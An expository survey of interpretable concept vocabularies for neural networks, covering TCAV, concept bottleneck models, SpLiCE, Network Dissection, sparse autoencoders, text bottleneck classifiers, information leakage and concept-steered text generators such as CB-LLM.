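# Human-readable concept vocabularies for audio and language models

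## What a concept vocabulary is and how image research built the first ones

A concept vocabulary is a set of directions or units inside a neural network, each with a human-readable name. It lets people describe in words what the network has computed about an input before giving its answer. Researchers developed the idea mostly on image classifiers, starting in about 2017, and later applied it to networks that handle text and sound.

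Suppose an audio network receives ten seconds of street noise in which a dog barks over the traffic and someone laughs near the end. The network turns the clip into a few hundred numbers, which a concept vocabulary might translate into traffic 0.5, dog barking 0.3 and laughter 0.2. Similarly, a network that predicts star ratings might receive the restaurant review "The pasta was superb, but we waited fifty minutes and nobody apologised." Its internal state might be described as strong praise for food, a strong complaint about service and no complaint about price. Anyone could write these lists from the clip or the review alone, so a list is useful only if it accurately describes the network. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

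Activations are the numbers a network computes at one of its layers for a given input. Together they form a vector, and a direction in the space of such vectors is a fixed mixture of the layer's units. An embedding is a vector that a network produces to represent a whole input, such as a clip or a sentence. A concept is a property of the input that people have a word or short phrase for, while a feature is one learned direction in the activations, whether or not it has a name. Single units often make poor concepts because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. To find out what a feature does, researchers can remove it from the activations and see what the model can no longer do (ablation), or raise and lower its value while the model runs and watch the output (steering).

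Researchers can build a concept vocabulary in two ways. They can choose words, such as "striped" or "laughter", and search the network for the direction that corresponds to each. This guarantees readable names but finds only concepts someone thought to look for. Alternatively, they can use an algorithm to learn features from the network, to be named afterwards. This can find features nobody expected, but it doesn't establish what they represent.

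### Choosing the words first

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, defined a concept by examples. To find "striped" in an image classifier, an analyst collects photos of striped things and a batch of random photos, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. The vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector. So far this shows only that the layer can tell stripes from other things. To learn whether stripes matter to the answer "zebra", the method, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), takes the derivative of the zebra score along that vector:

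$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here f(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x, h for the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and v for the concept vector at unit length. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. Any random set of photos also yields a vector with a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test ruled out a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras at one layer. The method needs little data. With 30 photos per concept from a search engine, it identified "arms" as the concept that mattered most for the class "dumbbell", consistent with earlier images of what the network had learned about that class.

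Searching a trained network for a concept assumes that the network learned it. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead built named concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concept scores that the prediction has to pass through. One part of the network, g, maps the image x to the scores, and another, f, maps the scores to the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). For knee x-rays, the layer held scores for 10 clinical properties, such as bone spurs, which the network used to predict a grade of arthritis. For photographs of 200 bird species, it held scores for 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The restriction had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. On an arthritis grading scale from 0 to 3, the version that learned concepts and grades jointly had a root mean square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. The joint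 version for birds misidentified the species in 19.9 percent of photographs, against 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

The bottleneck also lets a person correct the model's concept scores before it makes its final prediction. Replacing two concept scores with the radiologists' values cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This works only if each score measures the concept it is named for. When Koh and colleagues trained a version that put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, inserting the true values made its final predictions slightly worse. For the bird data, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the true image-by-image concept labels reach only about 37 percent accuracy, while the reported accuracy of bottleneck models is typically over 70 percent. The gap suggests leakage, which means that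 a concept score carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named for.

Bottlenecks of this kind need training images with concept labels, which are expensive. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, replaced the human labellers with two pretrained models. The language model GPT-3 produced 500 sentences about each class, which the method cut into short phrases such as "brown head with white stripes". The image-text model CLIP then scored how well each phrase fits each image. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings. The resulting bottlenecks averaged 85.7 percent accuracy across eleven datasets when trained on all the data, compared with 87.4 percent for a plain linear classifier. With one training image per class, they averaged 63.4 percent and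 the classifier 51.7 percent. However, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, observe that language models often propose properties that images cannot show, such as the taste of a food, and that a list written without reference to the image encoder may name things the encoder cannot capture.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, dropped the classification task and asked which words make up a CLIP embedding. Their vocabulary came from the captions of a dataset on which most CLIP variants train: the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after some filtering. The text encoder turns each entry into a vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix C. For an image embedding z, the method finds the weights w that solve

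$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda \|w\|_1$$

The first term is small when the weighted sum of word vectors is close to the embedding. The second grows with the total weight, which pushes most weights to zero and leaves roughly 5 to 20 words. Weights can't be negative, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Before solving, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding and the average word embedding to narrow the modality gap, the systematic difference between the embeddings of matching items from two media.

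The descriptions are often very good. The dog breed "curly-coated retriever" is described as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The description of monarch butterflies includes "lilac flowers", and a manual check found purple flowers in nearly half of the validation photos. The quantitative results are more mixed. Embeddings rebuilt from the words keep much of CLIP's accuracy at sorting images into classes, but they lie far from the original embeddings, often no closer than with a random vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is non-semantic noise. They may be right, but the words cannot be used to test this because they do not describe the missing part. An ablation gives firmer evidence. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88 to 69 percent, but lowered accuracy at telling gender only from 97 to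 96 percent. However, the edit acts on the rebuilt embedding, which contains only the words, so it does not establish that the original embedding encodes glasses in the same place.

### Learning the features first

The simplest features to name are the units a network already has. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled an image collection called Broden, most of it labelled pixel by pixel, and tested every unit of several classifiers against 1,197 concepts from colours to whole objects. For each unit they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then compared those regions with the regions that carry a given label:

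$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in either region}}$$

A unit took the name of its best match if this overlap exceeded 0.04. To check the names, raters looked at 15 images per unit with the active patches highlighted and said whether the name described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of these names at the highest convolutional layer of a scene classifier, compared with 91 percent of names that people had written. At the lowest layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent.

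Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the same layer. They mixed the 256 units of one layer by a random rotation. This loses no information, because a network that undoes the rotation afterwards classifies every image exactly as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent, so the original units are easier to name than random mixtures of them.

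An overlap of 0.04 is a very low bar for naming a unit after a concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that even the best units shown overlap with their concept by at most 30 percent. More fundamentally, it argues that a match does not show what the unit does in the network. It predicts that removing all 37 "airplane" units from one classifier would barely reduce its ability to recognise airplanes. This prediction is based on an argument rather than an experiment, but the overlap scores provide no evidence against it.

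A fixed word list adds a further limit, because a unit that tracks something absent from Broden will look meaningless. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for labelled data. Their method uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each image in an unlabelled set. It then runs the same images through the network under study and records how strongly each unit responds. Each unit gets the word whose scores best track its responses, by a measure that gives more weight to the most activating images. Units in a classifier's final layer allow a fair test because each stands for a known class. On a scene classifier, the method found the exact class name for 58 percent of the units it could be scored on, compared with 44 percent for Network Dissection with the same word list. Units inside the network have no known correct names, so Oikarinen and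 Weng had 500 randomly chosen ones judged by eye and found the names a good match for 65.5 percent.

Polysemantic units limit this kind of naming because no single word fits a unit that responds to unrelated things. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A network may encode more features than its layer has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and one unit takes part in several features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to undo this overlap. It rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early application of SAEs to text.

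In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, let x be a vector of d activations. The encoder turns it into n feature values z, in one of two ways:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

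$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature, a direction in activation space, and z gives the amount of each feature in the input. The TopK version minimises only the reconstruction loss, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. The ReLU version adds a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ to keep most values of z at zero, which also shrinks the remaining values. The arithmetic resembles that of SpLiCE, but SpLiCE fixes its columns in advance as the vectors of known words, whereas an SAE learns its columns, so its features have no names at first.

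The number of features n has to exceed d because, if superposition is real, there are more concepts than dimensions. Sparsity keeps such a large set from being arbitrary by forcing the SAE to represent each input with only a few features. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Many features in large SAEs die in training, meaning that they stop activating on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that dead features receive no gradient that could revive them. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90 percent of features died without countermeasures, but a different initialization and an extra loss term reduced this to 7 percent in the largest SAE.

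Good reconstruction is only weak evidence that an SAE has found structure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even 16 million features therefore miss a good deal of what the layer computes.

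The features still need names, and most are now labelled automatically by another model, which names each feature from the inputs that activate it most. On images, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP, named its features automatically and used them as a concept bottleneck. Gong and colleagues combine both routes. An SAE finds the features of CLIP's image encoder, and a multimodal language model describes the images that activate each one most. They use another prompt to score the phrases for how useful and visible they are, and keep those that pass as a word list for decomposing new images, much as in SpLiCE. The average accuracy over eleven tasks is 87.0 percent, close to the linear classifier's 87.4. However, the scoring step discards features that a language model rates as irrelevant to the task, and these are likely to include features that show the encoder relying on misleading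 cues, such as recognising a bird by its background.

### What images made easy

Nearly all of this work relied on resources that already existed for images. Broden merged several collections with concept labels, the bird photographs came with their attributes, and radiologists had already recorded bone spurs and joint spaces. CLIP supplied a common space for images and words that was good enough to replace much of the labelling. Images were also quick to check. A person can look over fifteen photos with highlighted patches in a few seconds and say whether "lamp" describes them. Fifteen ten-second recordings take two and a half minutes to hear, and even a careful reader may miss what fifteen passages of text have in common.

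Easy checking has the drawback of rewarding names that look right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

Kim and colleagues tested how well saliency maps and TCAV scores show what a network relies on. They trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and in some training sets the captions were often wrong. They then tested the networks on photos without captions to see what each had relied on, which for cabs was mainly the picture. Fifty people studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer, and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. They were right 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50,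 and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. TCAV scores for the same networks closely matched the results of the test without captions.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness at all, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation of it. On this view, the 71 percent for Network Dissection and the 65.5 percent for CLIP-Dissect measure plausibility, which is whether a word suits the pictures, and not whether the network uses the unit that way. By the same standard, concept bottlenecks need evidence of faithfulness even though they are designed to be interpretable. But Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since every explanation simplifies, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

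## Text classifiers that decide through named concepts

The first concept bottlenecks needed people to label every training image. With text, a large language model can do much of this work, because it can read a review, suggest what might matter in it and answer questions about it. Text Bottleneck Models query GPT-4 about every concept in every text. Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models are much cheaper, because they use ChatGPT only to write the list of concepts and score the texts with a much smaller model. Both come close to the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on some tasks, though part of their accuracy probably comes from leakage.

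### Asking GPT-4 about every concept

The method in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) starts with an empty list of concepts. In each round, it selects training texts that have similar concept scores but that the current model gets wrong, and gives GPT-4 up to 20 of them with their correct labels. If the list contains only "atmosphere" and "food quality", for example, a three-star review that praises both but complains about a short menu gets the same scores as a glowing five-star review. GPT-4 might propose "menu variety" to separate them. The new concept stays on the list only if it improves predictions on a sample of 100 training texts by a set margin. The method runs for 30 rounds, so a model has at most 30 concepts.

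Each concept comes with a question, a few permitted answers and a guide to choosing between them. GPT-4 extracts the relevant passages from a text, reasons about them and picks an answer, which becomes a number, usually +1, 0 or −1. For star ratings, a linear model then adds up the scores:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Here s is a concept's score, w is its learned weight, and b is a constant. Logistic regression does the same for class labels.

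Suppose b is 3.0 stars and the weights, which are made up, are 0.9 for food quality, 0.8 for service and 0.4 for value for money. For the review "The pasta was superb, but we waited fifty minutes and nobody apologised", GPT-4 scores food +1 and value 0, since the review doesn't mention prices. Suppose it also scores service 0, because the review never mentions a waiter. The prediction is then 3.0 + 0.9 = 3.9 stars. If someone checking the scores sees that a fifty-minute wait is a complaint about service and changes the 0 to −1, the prediction falls to 3.0 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 3.1 stars.

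The arithmetic shows exactly how the scores produce the rating, but how GPT-4 arrives at the scores remains opaque. GPT-4 reads the whole review each time it answers, so an angry tone could lower its score for the food as well.

Ludan and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets, most with 250 training texts and 250 test texts. On three sentiment datasets with class labels, it averaged 89.6 percent accuracy, compared with 90.0 percent for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4 answering directly after seeing up to ten examples. On six other tasks, such as sorting news by topic, it averaged 74.5 percent, compared with 82.3 percent for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The gap was widest on fake news, where the method scored 75.5 percent and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 95.0 percent. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment splits into independent parts, while one judgement about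 a news story can depend on another. For instance, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it.

The median correlation across concepts between GPT-4's scores and those of students from a graduate AI class was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but only 0.32 for fake news. The fake news correlation was lower partly because of concepts like "fact checking", which GPT-4 scored without any means of checking facts. So GPT-4 can give a confident score for a property that the text doesn't reveal.

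Three of the paper's authors judged the quality of the concepts on six datasets. They considered only 1 percent irrelevant, but 25 percent redundant and 15 percent leaky, meaning that the concept amounted to the task itself. Leaky concepts seem to improve accuracy, though the evidence is only five training runs on the same restaurant reviews, too few to be sure. The mean squared errors were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48, and the two best runs both contained concepts such as "dining experience" or "overall restaurant quality", which are close to the rating the model has to predict.

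Such a concept also makes correcting scores by hand less useful. Suppose the list for the pasta review included "overall dining experience" with a weight of 1.2, and training had reduced the weights for food and service to 0.3 and 0.2. If GPT-4 scores the overall experience 0, the first prediction is 3.3 stars. Correcting the service score lowers it by 0.2 stars instead of 0.8, because service now affects the prediction mostly through the overall score, which the correction leaves unchanged.

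The list can still reveal properties of a dataset. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the method chose concepts that concern only one of the two sentences, such as "hypothesis truthfulness". These concepts made visible a known shortcut in this dataset, where a model can guess many answers without comparing the sentences.

### Scoring concepts with a smaller model

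The number of GPT-4 queries grows with the number of concepts, both in training and for every new text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate that labelling the 560,000 training texts of DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, with 476 concepts would take over 266 million queries. Their alternative, the CB-LLM, has one version that classifies text and another that generates it.

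For classification, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, with one query per class. The negative class of a restaurant dataset might get "overpriced" and the positive class "amazing flavors". A sentence-embedding model E then turns each concept c and each text x into a vector, and the concept's score is their dot product:

$$S_j(x) = E(c_j) \cdot E(x)$$

These scores can be wrong, since a review may be close to "overpriced" in the embedding space merely because it discusses prices. Sun and colleagues therefore keep a score only if it is positive and the concept comes from the list for the text's true class, and set all others to zero. They then train a pretrained language model and a new bottleneck layer to reproduce the corrected scores from the text. Finally, they set negative bottleneck activations to zero and train a linear layer, with a penalty on its weights, to predict the class from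 the result.

Labelling all of DBpedia this way took 1.7 hours, or about a hundredth of a second per text. Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, took 8.8 hours to score 1,000 texts, or about 32 seconds each. The finished classifier can process a new text without querying a large model.

The table gives the percentage of test texts that Sun and colleagues classified correctly using RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, as the base model. "Llama 3 labels" means their adaptation of earlier methods, which uses concept labels from Llama 3 for 1,000 texts per dataset.

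| Dataset | Concepts | CB-LLM, uncorrected | CB-LLM, corrected | Llama 3 labels | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 208 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.6 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 248 | 93.1 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 97.8 |
| AG News (four topics) | 216 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 95.1 |
| DBpedia (14 classes) | 476 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 98.4 | 99.2 |

With corrected scores, the bottleneck loses almost no accuracy. Without the correction, it does worse than the version with Llama 3 labels on three of the four datasets, although it does better on all four when GPT-2 is the base. Much of the success therefore comes from the correction, which puts information about the correct class into the concept scores. A positive review containing a complaint about high prices gets a zero for "overpriced", because "overpriced" is on the negative list. To reproduce such scores for a new text, the network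 has to work out whether the review is positive before it can score "overpriced", so the bottleneck layer is partly a sentiment classifier whose units are named after more specific complaints.

An experiment with "overpriced" is consistent with this. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept from the trained Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79 percent) as complaining about prices. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the concept had caused the negative predictions. It probably had, but the language model detected no complaint about prices in the other 564 reviews, as one would expect if the unit also tracked general displeasure. The 79 percent would be more informative if compared with the share of all negative reviews that complain about prices.

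Crowdworkers rated how well the concept names fitted the texts that activated them most. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.1, against 2.8 for the version with Llama 3 labels, though the two versions tied at 3.5 on film reviews. Workers also preferred the CB-LLM's explanations of individual predictions in half of the comparisons. Sun and colleagues describe both tests as measuring faithfulness, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms they measure plausibility.

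Some concept names fit their published examples only loosely. The texts that most activate "great chemistry between actors" include praise for Salma Hayek alone and for Maggie Gyllenhaal alone. Those for "clever and unexpected humor" include a complaint about jokes that rely on knees in the crotch. "Good acting" and "humour" would be more accurate names.

### How a score can carry the answer

A concept score can leak the answer even when its name is specific and nobody puts the answer into the training data. Suppose a bottleneck scores "complaint about service" from 0 to 1, and a group of reviews that don't mention service is half positive and half negative. While learning to predict sentiment, the network could come to give 0.51 to each positive review and 0.49 to each negative one. If the next layer subtracts 0.5 and multiplies by 1,000, it gets +10 or −10, which a logistic function converts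 into a probability of 0.99995 or 0.00005 that the review is positive. The network then classifies every review in the group correctly, but the scores don't explain its predictions, because a reader would take both 0.51 and 0.49 to mean "unclear".

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give a more natural example from bird photographs. If a bird doesn't have a grey breast, a person labels that concept 0, but a network may output 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is grey, which helps it identify the species.

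Mutual information offers a way to measure this. I(C; Y) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the network's representation of it, and Y the label. In the example, the true value is the same for every review, so it carries 0 bits about sentiment. The score carries 1 bit, which is all there is to know about a label with two equally likely values. A score can also leak information about other concepts, when it reveals more about them than its true value would.

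*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both kinds of leakage for four image architectures, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.052. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, had 0.098. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that one would expect this because richer representations have more room for extra information. A third architecture scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts.

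These measures are harder to apply to text because they require true concept values, which few text datasets include. They would also miss "overall restaurant quality". Its true value already determines most of the star rating, so an accurate score for it adds no information beyond that value. To find such concepts, someone has to read the list with the task in mind, as Ludan and colleagues did.

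### Whether the remedies for images work on text

The simplest remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before the final prediction. This erases the difference between 0.31 and 0.29, but 0.51 and 0.49 become 1 and 0. Rounding does expose the leak in that case, because half of the reviews are now marked as complaining about service when anyone can see that they don't. It suits text well, since a language model can choose between fixed answers. Text Bottleneck Models work this way from the start, yet 15 percent of their concepts were still leaky. Rounding limits the information the decimals can carry, but it doesn't fix a concept that restates the question the classifier is meant to answer.

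Another remedy is to penalise the amount of information that passes from the input into the concept scores. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such penalties substantially lowered two leakage scores, even after a large fraction of the concepts had been removed. The result with missing concepts matters for text because no list covers everything a reviewer might mention, and a network can gain more accuracy by encoding extra information in the scores when useful concepts are missing. However, the penalty has the same limit as rounding, since an accurate score for "overall restaurant quality" would still reveal the rating.

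A third approach adds a set of unnamed units that carry the surplus information and also feed the prediction. The concept scores then have less of that information to carry, but *Clarity* (2026) points out that the model becomes partly a black box again. The CB-LLM for generating text uses such units because no list of concepts is enough for choosing every next word. In a classifier, the user would have to check how much each decision depends on the unnamed units.

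*Clarity* also argues that a model can be accurate and use few concepts while relying on the wrong ones. A short explanation is easier to read, but being short is not evidence that it is true. This applies to both text systems, which keep their explanations short by allowing only a few concepts or penalising the weights.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace concept scores with ordinary language. A multimodal model writes a caption for an image, and a classifier receives only the caption. They describe the design as free of leakage by construction, because no visual features can bypass the words. The design does keep out visual features that the caption doesn't name, but the caption can still name the class outright. Similarly, if a classifier judged a review's sentiment from a summary, the phrase "a disappointed customer" in that summary would already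 reveal that the review is negative.

### Concepts with three values, and concepts as adjectives

In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023) add a bottleneck layer to pretrained language models and train it on restaurant and film reviews with human concept labels. Each concept can be positive, negative or unknown, whereas concepts in image bottlenecks are usually just present or absent. They use three values because a review can praise the food, criticise it or not mention it, and a binary score would mix up two of these cases. ChatGPT suggests further concepts, such as "soundtrack" for films, and labels the texts that people haven't labelled. To limit the effect of its mistakes, they train on weighted blends of examples with human and machine labels.

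Koh and colleagues found that, for images, it made little difference whether the network learned concepts and answers together or one after the other. For text, Tan and colleagues found that learning them together gave better predictions of both. They attribute this to the capacity of pretrained language models, which lets the concept activations align better with the task labels. That alignment could also be leakage, a risk that Feng and colleagues warn is particularly severe in joint training. Better concept prediction doesn't rule out leakage, because a score for service can be accurate and still carry extra information about the rating.

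Classifying hate speech needs a different vocabulary, since a comment is often hateful because of its tone rather than its topic. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) use adjectives selected by social scientists. For each adjective, they ask a language model whether the word describes the text and record the probability that the reply would begin with "yes". This probability is the same every time, whereas sampled replies can vary.

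The scores form a vector v, which passes through what Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues call a relevance gate:

$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}(Wv) \odot v$$

The gate multiplies each adjective's score by a number between 0 and 1, and a small neural network then predicts the class from z. During training, a penalty discourages adjectives from being relevant to several classes. On five datasets of hateful, offensive and counter speech in English and German, the method achieved an average macro-F1 of 0.69, a measure that combines precision and recall and gives every class equal importance. The method outperformed the most recently published results on four of the five datasets. Combining the adjectives with an ordinary text representation improved performance by a further 1.8 percent on average, so the adjectives evidently miss some information in the text.

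The adjectives are easy to understand, but how the model combines them into an answer is harder to follow than a weighted sum. The matrix W lets every adjective affect the gate of every other, so correcting "sarcastic" by hand also changes how much "aggressive" counts. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* objects to text bottlenecks with non-linear predictors in general, because users can read the concepts but not how the model gets from them to its answer. The scores are also probabilities, so their exact values could leak information beyond what the adjectives name.

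### Searching for a better list

All these systems depend on having the right concepts, and a language model may not suggest them. Feng and colleagues address this with a Bayesian search, which treats the language model's suggestions as initial beliefs and lets the data overrule them. A model has a small number of concepts, each a question such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?" At each step, the search drops one concept and shows the language model a summary of part of the training data, usually about half. The language model proposes replacements. The search then tests them on the rest of the data. In the version with one candidate, it accepts the replacement with probability

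$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(\text{labels held back} \mid \text{new list})}{p(\text{labels held back} \mid \text{current list})}\right\}$$

where both probabilities also take account of the labels already seen. A replacement that explains the held-back labels better always gets in. One that explains them half as well gets in half the time, which keeps the search from settling too early. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search converges on the best concepts as the data grow, even if the language model's suggestions are poor. It is also fairly cheap. Going through a list of about five concepts five times means scoring about 25 batches of candidates, where earlier methods scored hundreds or thousands of concepts on every text.

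To test whether the search finds the right concepts, Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and generated artificial outcomes from five facts about each patient, such as whether they smoked or were unemployed. With 400 notes, the search predicted the outcomes as well as a model that was given the five true concepts from the start. This is stronger evidence than a plausibility rating because the correct concepts were known, but the test only covers data that follow a simple formula with five yes-or-no inputs.

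Their test on a real hospital problem, predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted, was less conclusive. It used 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing. A model based on laboratory values and similar records had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four concepts from the clinical notes raised it to 0.64, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement may be due to chance. Four clinicians rated the concepts 2.5 out of 3 for relevance and rated those from other methods 2.1 at most. They particularly liked concepts that suggested an action, such as making sure follow-up appointments were scheduled. Others, such as "complex medical history", were much vaguer.

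More recent work tries to avoid using a large language model. Bhan, Choho and colleagues, in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, build concept labels with a small language model and keep adding concepts that are both important and identifiable until the list is complete enough for the task. They report more complete lists and more accurate concept detection than competing methods. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) uses no concept list. Its network learns concept dimensions at several layers during training and bases its prediction on summaries of them. This avoids the restrictions of a list written in advance, but the dimensions don't start out with names, so someone has to work out what each one means.

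## Text generators with a layer of named concepts

A short list of concepts may be enough to predict a star rating, but choosing the next word of a text takes more information. To continue "The goalkeeper dived to her", a language model needs the information that the sentence is about football, that a noun should follow "her" and that goalkeepers dive to the left or right. A single score for "sport" would lose most of this. Generators with named concepts therefore have a second pathway of unnamed units for everything the named concepts leave out. This pathway can also carry the information that the named concepts are supposed to supply. The model may then write well and compute accurate concept scores without using those scores to choose words.

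### A named layer beside an unnamed one

In the version of the CB-LLM that generates text, Sun and colleagues start from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which turns the text so far into a vector. From this vector, one layer computes the named concept scores c, with negative values set to zero, and a parallel layer computes unnamed values u. A final linear layer combines them into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word):

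$$\text{token scores} = W_c\,c + W_u\,u$$

The concepts are the classes of the four datasets that Sun and colleagues used for classification, such as "sport" and "business" for news. Each model therefore has 2 to 14 named units, whereas the classifiers have hundreds.

The formula allows u to contain the topic as well. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the class from u, while training the unnamed layer to make those predictions uninformative. With four news topics, the training target for the unnamed layer is for the classifier to give each topic a probability of 25 percent. They discard the classifier after training.

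The steering test set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, and the model wrote 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text belonged to the chosen class. Text quality was measured by perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text better. "Separated" in the table means trained with the extra classifier, and the chance column is one divided by the number of classes.

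| Dataset | Chance (%) | Steering success, separated (%) | Steering success, not separated (%) | Perplexity, separated | Perplexity, not separated | Perplexity, ordinary Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 50 | 82 | 57 | 116.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 50 | 95 | 69 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 25 | 85 | 52 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 7 | 76 | 21 | 37.6 | 35.1 | 41.5 |

Separation clearly gives the named units more influence over the generated text, but it barely changed how well they detect a text's class. On AG News, the most active unit matched the class of 94.4 percent of texts with separation and 94.2 percent without. Accurate concept scores are therefore poor evidence that a generator uses them, since two models with equally accurate scores can respond very differently when someone changes those scores.

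Sun and colleagues consider the text similar in quality to the ordinary model's, since perplexity can rise to around 500 when sentences stop being fluent. This seems a little generous, because perplexity was twice the ordinary model's on Yelp, and separation nearly doubled it on film reviews.

The steering test is also fairly easy, because without a prompt the unnamed layer has no earlier text from which to pick up a competing topic. Switching on "sport" in the middle of a business story would be harder. Although training stopped one linear classifier from detecting the topic in the unnamed layer, a new or non-linear one might still detect it.

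Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether a user's query is harmless or harmful, and two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96 percent of test queries correctly, and its replies matched the setting of the control units 91 percent of the time. The test queries presumably resemble the training queries, so classification may be less accurate for harmful requests phrased in unfamiliar ways. Detecting a harmful query doesn't by itself make the reply safe, because the user sets the control units and can set them to produce toxic replies.

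### Choosing and labelling 33,732 concepts

The CB-LLM adds concepts to an existing language model, whereas Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, had them throughout its training on 1.35 trillion tokens. With 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, Steerling-8B appears to be the largest language model of this kind. Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and described it that June in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

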